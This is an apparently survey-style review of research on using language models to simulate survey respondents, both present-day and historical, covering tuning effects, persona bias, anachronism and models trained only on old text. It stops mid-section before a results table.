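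Tuning on people's ratings has a different goal. The developer wants replies that score well but usually also penalizes the model for moving too far from its earlier behavior. The ideal result is:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(rating / β)

β sets the strength of that penalty. Suppose a base model gives two answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, raters score the first answer one point higher, and β is 0.5. Tuning multiplies the first answer's weight relative to the second by e², or about 7.4, and the probabilities become 92% and 8%. A mild preference for the first answer is enough to cause this shift, even if the raters don't object to the second.

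Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026) add in *SimBench* that pretraining heavily penalizes a model for ruling out something people actually write, while tuning penalizes it little for leaving out some of the acceptable replies. During tuning, the model can therefore settle on a few replies that reliably score well.

The argument has some direct support from a 2024 study by Kirk and colleagues, cited in *Answering the persona, not the person*. The study found that reinforcement learning from human feedback significantly reduced the variety of a model's output compared with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies. That comparison separates the effect of ratings from the effect of tuning in general.

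### Base and tuned versions of the same model

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with 60 groups of Americans. Some models tuned on human feedback leaned left, while the base models seemed closest to moderates, perhaps only because moderates' answers were near an even split. All these models are now very old.

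*SimBench* is much larger. It combines 20 data sets, from the Afrobarometer to moral dilemmas and gambling choices, and tests 45 models, the newest of them from 2025. The score compares a model's predicted distribution of answers with the human one:

score = 100 × (1 − model's distance from people / even split's distance from people)

The distance is the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. Hu and colleagues average the denominator over each data set. A perfect prediction scores 100, and an even split across the options scores 0 on average. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and the best base model, OLMo-2 32B, scored 15.9.

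Hu and colleagues then compared 13 pairs of base and tuned models to see how the benefit of tuning depends on how much people disagree. They measured disagreement with normalized entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when people split evenly across the options. Where people largely agreed, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew and vanished at an entropy of about 0.8, which on a yes-or-no question is a split of roughly 76 to 24. On more divided questions, the base models did better.

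Base models may have beaten tuned models on divisive questions without knowing much about people. The result may therefore be a less serious problem for silicon sampling than it looks, even though most political questions worth polling are divisive. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that base models' answers split nearly evenly, which would match people's answers well where they are divided and badly where they agree. In *SimBench*, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B scored only 1.2, barely better than an even split would. The reported correlation of −0.94 between disagreement and the benefit of tuning also overstates how consistent the pattern is, because it comes from averages over large groups of questions.

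The researchers also tried to separate the good and bad effects of tuning. Tuned models' answers had 0.11 less entropy, a measure of variety. Each point of entropy was associated with a score 15.6 points higher, so they estimated that the loss of variety lowered scores by about 1.7 points. Tuning's other effects raised scores by 6.5 points, for a net gain of 4.7. The researchers call this a causal analysis, but it is a regression on existing models. An experiment would have to change only the variety of a model's answers.

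Hu and colleagues also got answers from the two versions of each model in different ways, reading token probabilities from the base version but asking the tuned version to state what percentage of people would choose each option. When they read token probabilities from the tuned versions too, those versions' scores fell sharply, often far below zero. Much of the lost variety is therefore still available to a tuned model. This fits Gong and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o-mini estimated a group's distribution far better than it acted out the group's members.

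OLMo-2's developers released the model at several stages of tuning, so the *SimBench* scores show what happened along the way:

| Stage | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.6 | 13.8 | 15.9 |
| After imitating example replies | −11.4 | −20.5 | 11.3 |
| After training on preferences | −19.6 | 9.4 | 19.8 |
| Final version | −21.4 | 9.6 | 18.3 |

Preference training lowered the scores only in the smallest model. In the two larger ones, the scores fell after the model learned to imitate examples, and preference training brought them back up. The score measures overall accuracy rather than variety. The first drop is uncertain because the base models answered by a different method, but the changes during preference training are comparable, and they don't support blaming human ratings for everything that goes wrong in tuning.

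The effect of tuning depends on what developers train the model to do, and it does not always make a model worse on questions that divide people. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. It scored 8.5 on *SimBench*, compared with 1.2 for the base model and 16.6 for the ordinary tuned version. Unlike the ordinary version, it did better on questions that divided people than on those where they agreed.

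### When tuning changes which side a model takes

Tuning can also change the direction of a model's opinions. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared base and tuned versions of seven small models from American, French and Chinese developers. The models read short accounts of disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and chose which country had acted more justifiably. The researchers switched the countries' roles and order, and asked which had acted less justifiably, so that a model could not appear biased just because it favored one answer letter.

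The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which had learned mainly from Chinese text, was close to neutral toward China. After tuning, its odds of siding with China were about 18 to 1, even in English. In six of the seven model families, tuning moved the model in the direction one might expect from its developer's home country, with Western models becoming less favorable to China. But a split at least that lopsided would occur by chance one time in eight, and only Qwen clearly sided with China after tuning.

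The study's title claims more than this. The study acknowledges that base models may have biases that don't show up when they choose between two letters. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites work that could not measure base models' political bias with surveys because the answers changed too much with the wording. Waight and colleagues changed a model's politics with documents alone. Together, the experiments show that either text or tuning can give a model a national bias, but not how much each contributes to the bias of a particular commercial model.

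### How models use the persona

Models can also misrepresent a person by relying too heavily on the description they receive. *Answering the persona, not the person* tested this with 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each persona listed 31 facts about one respondent: the country, nine facts about circumstances such as age and health, and ratings of 21 personal values, such as following rules or caring for nature. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 questions as that person.

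The researchers measured how well the 31 facts predicted the answers of the real people and of the models. The table splits the variance of the answers into the part the persona predicts and the part it does not, with the total human variance set to 1.

| | Real people | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted by the persona | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Not predicted | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
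| Total | 1.000 | 0.872 | 0.615 |

Four-fifths of the variation among real people comes from things the persona does not mention, such as personal history, mood and mistakes in answering. The models lose most of this variation and replace some of it by exaggerating the effects of the facts the persona does mention. The total variation can therefore look nearly right, as Gemini's does, even though it comes from the wrong source. On six of the 15 questions, Gemini's answers varied more than people's. The same process can make groups too different from each other and members of each group too alike.

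It also explains why the models can match averages well but predict individuals poorly. Their answers correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with the answer that the survey data would predict for someone with a given profile, while real people's answers correlated with it at only 0.44. But the models' answers correlated less with those of the actual person being simulated, at 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini.

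Rerunning the simulation does not restore the missing variety. When GPT-5-mini answered three times for each of 1,000 personas, the variation between runs was only 12% as large as the human variation that the persona could not predict.

The models relied most on whichever fact was closest in meaning to the question. When GPT-5-mini rated its personal responsibility for reducing climate change, the persona's rating of caring for nature accounted for 62% of the predictable variation. Among real people it accounted for 25%, and country mattered more. This may explain why Wang's study of the same survey instead found that the country label had nearly all the influence. The personas there did not include this long list of values, so the small models may have had no fact that seemed more relevant than country.

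The researchers tested this by removing the three most influential facts for each question. Doing so eliminated about half of the variation that the persona had explained, and the model relied more on a few of the remaining facts. GPT-5-mini was therefore using the facts that the statistics had identified. However, the values always came last in the prompt, right before the question, and the researchers never varied this order. A model might give less weight to the values if they appeared earlier. The researchers also acknowledge that they can't tell whether tuning caused the loss of variety, since they tested no base models.

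If models read too much into a label, labels that suggest strong opinions should do the most harm. The *SimBench* results fit this prediction. When Hu and colleagues asked five leading models about a specific group instead of the general population, the average score fell by 9.9 points for groups defined by how religious they are but by only 1.2 for men and women. They had chosen questions on which groups differ, so the typical loss is probably smaller.

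### A bias that matches no human group

All these explanations assume that a model's errors reflect people in some way, whether they are the authors of its training text, the raters, or a stereotype of the person in the prompt. Boelaert and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?*, disagree. They contrast three views of simulated respondents, which make different predictions:

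| View | What a survey should show |
|---|---|
| Representativity | With a suitable persona, the answers match the real group's |
| Social bias | The answers lean toward the same social group on most topics |
| Machine bias | The answers vary little on any one topic, and the direction of the error changes unpredictably between topics |

On each question, the answers from Boelaert and colleagues' models covered only a small part of the range of human opinion, and that part changed from one question to the next. They conclude that critics are right to distrust silicon samples but wrong to think that the models represent the views of a particular class or country. An early abstract of their work, in *Les LLM ont-ils leur propre vision du monde ?* (2024), attributes most of the error to the nature of current language models rather than to their training data alone. But a survey of finished models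 can only show the pattern of errors, and the experiments with training text and tuning are better evidence of the cause.

Other studies support part of the machine-bias view. A model can be closer to Swedes than to Bulgarians and still not resemble Swedes. The GPT model that Atari and colleagues tested, for example, did not closely match even the populations nearest to it. Ratto also found that different models distort the same group in different ways.

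But the errors do not look completely random. Models from several developers lean toward rich Western countries by default. If each model's bias changed direction at random, this lean should mostly cancel out over many questions. Social bias therefore seems to explain a modest, consistent lean, while machine bias describes the large errors on single questions.

Some errors that appear random may come from the questionnaire. In Wang's study, reversed scales led Qwen to rank countries backwards. A researcher who overlooked the scales would see a bias that changed direction unpredictably between questions. A fair test of machine bias therefore has to vary the format as well as the topic.

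Another useful check is whether a model matches the same group best on every topic. For each topic, Santurkar and colleagues found the group whose answers the model matched best and divided its similarity score by that of the worst-matched group. Under social bias, the same group should be the best match on most topics by a clear margin, whereas under machine bias the best-matched group should keep changing.

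If each model had its own random bias, two models from different developers would err in the same direction on only about half the questions. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Gemini and GPT-5-mini did so on 12 of 15. Both portrayed people as more interested in politics, more worried about climate change and less religious than they really were. Chance alone would produce at least 12 matches about 2% of the time if the questions were independent, but several covered related subjects, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. Similar training text, similar tuning or a shared tendency to give respectable answers could each explain the agreement. The two models erred in opposite directions on whether most people can be trusted. Gemini's simulated Europeans were about half a standard deviation less trusting than real Europeans, while GPT-5-mini's were about half a standard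 deviation more trusting.

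## Can a present-day model answer as people of the past would?

A researcher who uses a model to simulate Bulgarians can check its answers against a survey of Bulgarians. A historian who uses one to simulate people of 1880 has much less to check against, because nobody surveyed them. Simulating them is also harder because the model's training text includes a great deal written after 1880, much of it about the period itself.

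### Why an instruction does not remove later knowledge

What a model learns in training is stored in its parameters, and a prompt leaves those unchanged. Telling the model that it is 1880 only changes which continuations it treats as likely. Many of the texts that mention 1880 are textbooks, biographies and historical novels from later decades, so the prompt makes their contents more likely too. A simplified version of the result is:

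P(answer | prompt) = w × P(answer | period text) + (1 − w) × P(answer | later text)

Suppose, using invented figures, that 20% of the people who wrote about votes for women in 1880 were in favor, but 70% of the characters in later novels set in 1880 are. If a model gives one third of the weight to text from the period and two thirds to the novels, about 53% of its simulated people of 1880 will support votes for women. A real model doesn't keep old and new text apart like this, but it can mix them in the same way.

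Forecasting questions can test whether a model is able to ignore what it knows. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) gave nine models 470 questions from forecasting tournaments held between 2023 and 2025 and told them to use only knowledge from before a certain date. If the instruction had worked, the models would have done no better on events that their training data covered than on later events. It failed, even though the models had to ignore only a few recent years, while answering as someone from 1880 would require ignoring more than a century.

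Johansen, Koschnick and Vedel (2026), in *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history*, conclude that careful prompting only partly solves the problem. They say the model uses modern knowledge to imitate a historical perspective, and fills gaps in its knowledge of the period with modern information.

### Knowledge, assumptions and style

An anachronism is any knowledge, assumption or style in an answer that doesn't belong to the period. An answer that avoids one kind can still be full of another.

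An anachronism of knowledge is a fact that nobody in the period knew yet. In the early twentieth century, many writers explained beriberi as a fungal disease, whereas a modern model has learned that it comes from a lack of vitamin B1. When *TimeCapsule* (2026) asked about "computer" and "airplane", OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave present-day definitions. A model trained on nineteenth-century text connected "computer" with calculation, then with medical statistics, and ended up describing an enlarged lung. That answer contains no later knowledge, but it is wrong for the period, when a computer was a person who did calculations.

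Early twentieth-century descriptions of places outside Europe often include generalizations about race, which developers train modern assistants to avoid. A model simulating a traveler from 1910 may therefore get every date and place name right but still express the attitudes of a tactful person today.

Style, which covers vocabulary, spelling and sentence structure, is the easiest of the three to measure, since software can compare thousands of passages. A reference book can settle most doubts about knowledge. Assumptions are harder to check. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) warns that later social values could have slipped unnoticed even into a model trained only on old text, because finding them means drawing out particular answers and judging each one. Yet assumptions matter most when simulating a survey. A historian asking what people thought of divorce can accept modern wording as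 long as the opinions fit the period.

### A test with prose from 1905 to 1914

In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) tried two inexpensive ways to make a modern model write like someone from the early twentieth century. They first prompted GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, with a paragraph from a book published between 1905 and 1914, told it the date, and asked for at least 200 more words in the same style. They also tried a prompt with 20 examples instead of one.

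People are not good at dating short passages, so the researchers trained another language model, RoBERTa, to do it, using American texts from 1810 to 2009. Its estimates for the real passages peaked in the early twentieth century. For GPT-4o's continuations they peaked in the twenty-first. The researchers compared the two sets of estimates using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ Σ p log(p / m) + ½ Σ q log(q / m)

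The score compares the share of real passages that the judge assigned to each date with the share of the model's passages. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. GPT-4o scored 0.310 with one example and 0.350 with 20, so the extra examples didn't help. GPT-1914, a small model the team trained from scratch on books from 1880 to 1914, scored 0.006.

Fine-tuning worked much better. After further training on about 2,000 pairs of period passages and their continuations, the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 0.002. By this measure, its prose was as convincing as GPT-1914's. But the judge had only learned to estimate dates, probably from fairly coarse features of style, so a passage could score well while containing a modern fact or attitude.

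To look for such errors, Underwood and his colleagues chose 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently. One was an encyclopedia entry on Alsace, which then belonged to Germany. Another, from 1913, described a sunrise on the moon as richly colored, because nobody had yet seen photographs of a world without an atmosphere. For each passage, the researchers wrote a question that it could answer. They then spent $29.50 fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on about 200 of these question-and-passage pairs and had it answer questions they had held back.

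Three experts then judged whether each model's answers were plausible for a writer in 1914. They found this hard because they often had to look things up and had to decide how ethnocentric an answer should be to fit the period. They agreed 79% of the time, but they judged about two-thirds of the answers plausible, so they would have agreed more than half the time by chance. They saw no genuine passages, so the test can't show how often experts would reject those.

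A second test fixed this. A new group of experts saw four unlabeled answers to each question, three from models and one from a real book, and picked the one they thought came from the book.

| Source of the answer | Judged plausible for 1914 | Chosen as the real passage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 64% | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 80% | 30% |
| Books from 1905–1914 | not tested | 56% |

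The experts chose the real passage more than twice as often as they would have by guessing, so the fine-tuned model did not fool them as it had fooled the automated judge. They were still wrong 44% of the time, mostly because they chose the fine-tuned model's answer. In the 128 cases where they chose either that answer or the real passage, they chose the real passage 83 times (65%). They seldom mistook the ordinary models' answers for the real passage. Depending on the model, up to a fifth of those answers contained a giveaway, such as a remark that something was not yet known in 1914.

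Underwood and colleagues tentatively concluded that reliably simulating historical views may require a model trained from scratch on period text. Their experiment is limited evidence for this because it covered one decade and two models from 2024, with only a few hundred examples for fine-tuning. They describe it as a test of simple strategies rather than the best possible ones. Researchers have since tested the idea of training from scratch with larger models than GPT-1914.

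The result on prompting is already out of date for style. According to *Chronologic* (2026), a newer benchmark, when GPT-6 is prompted for writing from 1884, an automated judge usually dates the text to within four years of that date, though the model's female characters may be exaggeratedly pious. A judge of style would miss this anachronism, which resembles the way models exaggerate the effect of a persona's traits when they simulate living people.

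Current models can also misread the period texts that a simulation depends on. Johansen and his colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to label the emotions and irony in 200 paragraphs from seventeenth-century English books, then compared its labels with their own. For the six emotions, the labels matched 94% of the time on average, but when an emotion is rare, a model can score high on this measure by almost never reporting it. The F1 score avoids this problem by combining the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of real cases it finds. The model's average F1 was 0.69 for the emotions, and its F1 for irony was 0.60. Johansen and his colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove their own labels were better, but in two paragraphs they examined closely, the model had missed the historical context and misunderstood the writer's position. A model that takes satire literally could attribute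 to people of the seventeenth century the opinions that the satirist was mocking.

### Filling in the missing years of a survey

For recent decades, researchers can replace much of the guesswork with real survey answers. In *AI-Augmented Surveys*, Kim and Lee (2023) set out to estimate how Americans would have answered General Social Survey questions in years when the survey did not ask them. The survey began in 1972 but has not asked every question every year. In their data, for example, a question on whether same-sex couples should have the right to marry appears only from 2006 to 2018.

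The study used Alpaca-7B, an open model from 2023, only to turn the wording of each question into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for questions with similar meanings. It did not have the model answer as someone from 1985. A second list represents each respondent and a third represents each survey year. These two start out random, and training adjusts them until a small network can combine all three lists to predict whether a person agreed. Alpaca itself does not change. The latest version of the study covers 68,846 people and 3,699 questions, each reduced to two possible answers.

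To test the method, Kim and Lee hid about a tenth of the data at a time. In one test, they hid all the answers to a question in a particular year. In another, they hid a question completely, as if it had never appeared in a survey.

| | Question missing in one year | Question never asked |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ranking a random "agree" above a random "disagree" | 0.862 | 0.701 |
| Correlation between predicted and real shares agreeing | above 0.98 | 0.68 |
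| Predicted shares within five points of the real one | 73.6% | 17.5% |

Guessing would score 0.5 in the first row. The columns differ because the method has more information about some missing questions than others. When a question is missing in 1985, the method can use the answers people gave to it in other years, which show roughly how popular the opinion is and who tends to hold it. It can also use the other answers from the people surveyed in 1985. When no survey has asked a question, the method still has data about the people, but only the wording connects the new question to the old ones. This is also when a researcher would most like to replace a survey.

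The survey year contributed very little. When Kim and Lee shuffled the numbers that represent the years, the score for missing years fell only from 0.857 to 0.849. Shuffling the numbers that represent the respondents lowered it to 0.720. The likely reason is that each respondent took part in only one year, so their other answers already reflect the period. Most of the information about 1985 therefore comes from the people surveyed that year rather than from the language model.

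The researchers also compared their estimates with polls by other organizations. In years when the General Social Survey had not asked a question, the estimates correlated with those polls at 0.79 and differed from them by 12 points on average. That is close to the 11-point average difference between the survey and the other polls when both asked the same question in the same year. The survey stopped asking in 1996 about busing, a policy of sending children to schools outside their neighborhoods to end racial segregation, but the estimate for 2019 was close to the result of a Gallup poll from that year.

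A much simpler method did about as well overall. It fits a trend line to each question's history and needs no language model. But a trend line needs at least two years of data, and the survey has asked 60% of its questions only once. Kim and Lee's method is most useful for those questions, where its estimates were off by an average of five points.

Kim and Lee's simulation still has some of the faults of other simulations. It made people in the same demographic group too alike, and its predictions were less accurate for racial minorities and for people with less education or income. Estimates for the distant past are also hard to verify. The polls on same-sex marriage used as a check go back only to 1992, so the simulation's curve for the 1970s and 1980s is unconfirmed. Many Americans in 1972 may never have considered the question, in which case the estimate describes an opinion they would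 have formed only if asked.

The method can't go back much further than this, because it needs real people's answers from the period, and the archive of other polls that Kim and Lee used starts in 1935.

### Predicting the split over COVID-19

A model whose training data ends before an event can't have learned how people reacted to it. Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans (2024), in *In Silico Sociology*, used such a model to ask whether Americans' political division over COVID-19 was already implicit in the politics of 2019. The model was GPT-3, the base model behind the first silicon samples, and its training text ended in October 2019.

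Each prompt began with a statement of political identity, such as "I am a strong conservative and a lifelong Republican", followed by the speaker's vote in 2016 and low opinion of the other party. The researchers then added that a new coronavirus had caused a pandemic and that an issue, such as compulsory face masks, was controversial. GPT-3 completed a sentence like "I believe this is a". The researchers covered 49 issues with 179 wordings, and collected 500 completions for each wording from each political side, or 179,000 in all. Software scored each completion by which of two opposing phrases, such as "good idea" and "bad idea", was closer to it in meaning.

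The researchers counted a prediction as correct if the simulated liberals and conservatives differed in the same direction as real ones did in surveys from the pandemic. 84% of the predictions were correct, compared with about half expected from guessing. GPT-3's liberals were more willing to wear masks and be vaccinated, and its conservatives were more likely to want these to be personal choices. When the researchers had the model continue with "This is because", the conservative answers appealed more to freedom and distrust of government, and the liberal ones appealed more to safety and trust in science.

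Someone who assumed that liberals accept government rules and conservatives resist them would have predicted the two sides' views on most of the COVID-19 issues, including requiring proof of vaccination on planes and in restaurants, where GPT-3 had the sides reversed. Kozlowski and his colleagues reply that the outcome looks obvious only in hindsight. Research in psychology had linked conservatism to fear of threats and contamination, and in 2014 Republicans worried more than Democrats about Ebola. GPT-3 similarly, but wrongly, predicted that conservatives would be more afraid of COVID-19. Some of its simulated conservatives called the virus a Chinese weapon. The researchers suggest that such errors may show where history could have gone another way, though the model may simply have been wrong.

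A more serious hindsight problem is that the researchers wrote the questions after the event. They knew that masks, lockdowns and vaccine mandates would become the points of dispute, and the prompts stated that people disagreed about them. Nobody in 2019 could have supplied that list. The experiment shows that GPT-3 could often predict which side would take which position once a dispute existed, but not that it could have predicted the dispute itself.

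Its measure of success is also lenient, because a model can get the direction right but misjudge the size of the gap or how many people on each side held the view. The personas were committed partisans, whose opinions are the easiest to simulate. For 35 of 37 questions about established issues such as abortion and gun control, most wordings gave the right direction. This is a useful check on the method, but as Kozlowski and colleagues point out, the training text included discussion of those issues and could not have included any about the pandemic.

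The assumption that GPT-3 saw no text from after its stated cutoff may be wrong. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past that date. GPT-3's could therefore reach into early 2020, and a sizable partisan gap over the virus had opened by March. But some of the model's statements make it unlikely that it knew much about the pandemic. In one, it justified fear of the virus by saying that it had killed about 60% of those infected.

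The approach is hard to repeat for other periods because it depended on a capable model whose training happened to end just before a major event. Kozlowski and his colleagues propose that developers train models on text in chronological order and save a copy at each stage, so that researchers could ask new questions of a model from any period.

### What models know about past societies

To answer as a medieval Javanese farmer would, a model should at least be able to give accurate facts about medieval Java. The broadest test of this ability, *Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)* (Hauser, Kondor and colleagues, August 2024), covered seven models and about 36,000 facts on 600 societies. The facts came from Seshat, a database that historians and archaeologists have been building since 2011. For each question, the model had to classify a feature of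 a society, such as writing, as present, absent, inferred present or inferred absent. The two inferred answers were for cases with only indirect evidence.

The researchers calculated accuracy separately for each of the four correct answers and averaged the results, so a model that always said "present" would score 25%. The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 46.0%, and the worst, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 33.6%. Even when the models didn't have to judge how direct the evidence was and chose only between "present" and "absent", the best score was 63.2%, where guessing would give 50%.

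Accuracy was lowest for Oceania and sub-Saharan Africa, and sub-Saharan Africa also gets the least attention in tests on living populations. Accuracy was higher for early periods than for recent ones, with GPT-4 Turbo scoring 55.3% on societies from 8000 to 6000 BCE and 38.7% on those after 1500 CE. Questions about early societies may be easier, since it takes no expertise to work out that a Neolithic village had no paper money. The higher score therefore doesn't necessarily reflect greater knowledge of the Stone Age.

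These scores are dated, and little has replaced them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM* page lists results for seven models, and the top ones all date from 2024. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a review, found that models built for step-by-step reasoning had not been systematically tested on historical tasks. Other tests provide some newer evidence. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Act as Historians?*, asked 18 models about China's imperial examinations and found that even the best struggled with complex research questions. Hutchinson (2026), in *Benchmarking as Source Criticism*, compared five history benchmarks and found that scores fell sharply when the questions moved from Western to global history, or from multiple choice to open answers. A high score on a school-level history test is therefore poor evidence that a model can describe life in an unfamiliar society.

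Language models can be less accurate about a more recent period than about an older one. *What Do Language Models Know About the Past?*, presented to American sociologists in August 2026, compared six models' accounts of what Americans did for a living between 1850 and 2024 with census data. The models did well for 1850–1880 and from 1950 onward but seemed to do worse for 1900–1940. The dip appeared in every model, regardless of size or design, which points to a gap in the training text. The study suggests that copyright keeps many sources from these decades out of the training data, and that the internet contains little about them. Copyright explains the gap better for the 1930s than for the earlier decades, because in the United States it has already expired on books published before 1931.

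A historian can give a simulated America of 1920 the right number of farmers and typists by basing the personas on the census. But the census did not record people's opinions, so the model still has to supply them.

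## Do models trained only on old text do better?

Developers train historical language models, also called vintage models, only on text from before a chosen date, such as 1930, so the models have no later knowledge to suppress. After testing GPT-4o, Underwood and his colleagues suspected that reliable simulations of the past might need such a model, though the one they trained was small. Several teams have since built larger ones. These models assign authentic old prose a higher probability than comparable modern models do, but the leading commercial models now write better imitations of it.

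### Building Talkie-1930

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) presented Talkie-1930, which has 13 billion parameters and was the largest vintage model they knew of at its release in April. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the cutoff because US copyright still covers many later works.

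Software had to convert scans of these old pages into text, and it makes many mistakes. In one sample from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, stray symbols and misread letters garble many of the words. Levine and colleagues found that, with the same amount of computation, a model trained on ordinary scanned text achieved only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple rules that delete obvious junk text raised this to about 70%. Newer transcription systems make fewer mistakes, but they contain language models and sometimes insert modern facts into old texts.

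Instruction tuning normally uses examples of a modern assistant's replies, which would also have taught Talkie modern knowledge and manners. Levine and colleagues instead took their first examples from old books with a regular layout, such as etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and dictionaries. Talkie still followed instructions poorly, so they used a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge Talkie's replies and trained Talkie toward the ones Claude preferred. Claude's average rating of Talkie's replies rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained Talkie on selected conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6.

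They also trained a twin of the base model on modern web pages, using the same design and amount of computation. Talkie did worse than its twin on standard tests, but leaving out questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Modern wording can also put a vintage model at a disadvantage. *A Language Model from 1913* includes a test of common sense with everyday scenes rewritten in older English. Qwen3-4B, a modern model, scored 66.2% on the original scenes and 54.0% on the rewritten ones, while Talkie's score barely changed, from 51.2% to 52.3%.

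### How later knowledge gets in

Despite the filtering, Talkie shows temporal leakage, meaning that it learned some information from after its intended period. In a published example, it correctly named Franklin D. Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed New Deal laws, but got some of the dates wrong. The announcement attributes this reply to an earlier, smaller version in one place and to the released model in another. The released model also learned some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

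Levine and colleagues had filtered out documents containing telltale sequences of words, but such filters miss some modern text. A library may have recorded the wrong date for a book, or a modern editor may have added an introduction and footnotes. *A Language Model from 1913* traces two leaks in its 7.24-billion-parameter model, TypewriterLM, to journals cataloged under the year the series began. Volumes printed decades later passed the 1913 date filter, which is how TypewriterLM learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

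One way to look for leakage is to measure how improbable a model finds a description of an event:

bits per byte = −Σ log₂ p(token) / number of bytes

A token with a probability of 1/8 adds three bits to the sum. If a model has learned nothing from after its cutoff, the sum should be higher for descriptions of later events. Talkie's sums rose for events after 1930, most sharply for those of the 1950s and 1960s. TypewriterLM's developers found a similar rise around their model's cutoff, while the sums for a modern Llama model stayed nearly flat. But an average over many events can hide a few that leaked into the training data, so the developers also asked each model about 1,744 events and had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite mark the answers. The lower figure in each range counts only answers that also gave the right year.

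| Model | Events before its cutoff recalled | Events after its cutoff recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Talkie, tuned | 34.5–53.3% | 0.0–0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, tuned | 6.2–20.3% | 0.1–0.6% |
| TimeCapsule | 0.0–0.5% | 0.0% |

*TimeCapsule*, the Victorian model with a cutoff of 1875, shows no sign of leakage on this test, but it could hardly recall anything from its own period either. A weak model can pass a leakage test just because it recalls so little. The same applies to base models. Before tuning, Talkie gave the right year and details for only 2.9% of the earlier events, so testing only the base model would have missed most of what it had learned.

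Tuning also introduces modern influences. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that feedback from a modern AI inevitably makes Talkie's behavior anachronistic. After the rounds of tuning that Claude judged, a smaller version of Talkie had begun answering in the numbered-list style of web articles. Tuning could have shifted attitudes as well. If Claude rated tactful replies higher, the tuned model might express more tolerant views than its sources do, and there would be no misplaced fact to reveal the change. The announcement includes no test for this.

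TypewriterLM's developers tried to prevent this by limiting every reply in the tuning data to words from a single passage written before 1914, plus a short list of function words such as "the". A program discarded any reply that broke this rule. Claude Opus wrote the first thousand questions to go with these replies, and a version of the historical model then wrote most of the rest. Modern models still influenced the data by helping to select the examples, but they could not add vocabulary to the replies.

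### What year Talkie answers from

A cutoff of 1930 limits what a model should know about, but it does not make the model answer as someone living in 1930. *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, a post on the Res Obscura blog, reports an informal check by Benjamin Breen, a historian who tested Talkie before its release. Breen asked Talkie "what year is it?" 100 times, and the median answer was around 1860. It could name Herbert Hoover as the current president, but another reply named James Buchanan and gave Lincoln as his expected successor. Simon Willison reports on his weblog that when he asked Talkie for code that draws a pelican riding a bicycle, it replied that such a picture "was generated in 1860".

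Breen also asked Talkie 70 times for its profession, age and home. The people it described were overwhelmingly male, and a surprising number lived in London. Their occupations included physician, journalist, compositor and "gentleman". These are the sort of people who wrote and printed books in the nineteenth century.

Breen suspects that the etiquette manuals, which include *Beadle's Dime Book of Practical Etiquette* (1859), made the tuned model more Victorian than the base model. This is plausible, but Breen did not repeat the questions with the base model or with a version tuned on other books. In a later prototype, *Who does Talkie say it is?*, Breen asks Talkie who it is while turning single neurons up or down. The replies range from an Egyptian "sin-cleanser" to Rebellion personified. They show how easily the default identity changes, but not how often each alternative appears, because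 the site highlights the strangest replies.

A researcher who drew a hundred unprompted answers from Talkie would therefore get answers that reflect a mixture of decades and mostly men's writing. To simulate someone from a particular year or a particular kind of person, the researcher has to specify this in the prompt, and the model has to use that information correctly.

### A benchmark made from period texts

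*Chronologic* tests this ability. Ted Underwood, who led the earlier study of GPT-4o, worked with six colleagues to write 866 questions based on 187 English-language sources from 1831 to 1930. They used diaries, letters, trial records, textbooks and fiction, and avoided famous authors whose work a model might have memorized. They also sought out a wider range of voices, including books by women, the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man, and English books published in cities such as Bombay and Tokyo.

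Each question describes who is supposed to be answering it. One asks how central the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, and the model must answer as Baman Das Basu, an Indian physician, nationalist and historian, would have in 1922. Basu wrote in his own book that Indians themselves took the first steps. A wrong answer comes from an authentic British government report of 1882, which credits Macaulay. Other questions test whether a model avoids using knowledge that the source it is simulating could not have had. A radio handbook of 1924 could not explain the advantages of the ferrite rod antenna, which engineers had not yet invented, so the right answer is "insufficient information".

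Underwood's team scored the models in two ways. The first requires access to a model's probabilities, so it works only for open models. Each question comes with one or more authentic answers and three to seven wrong or anachronistic ones. The researchers calculate the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to each answer, and count the answer with the highest average as the model's choice. This table shows the percentage of questions for which the model chose an authentic answer.

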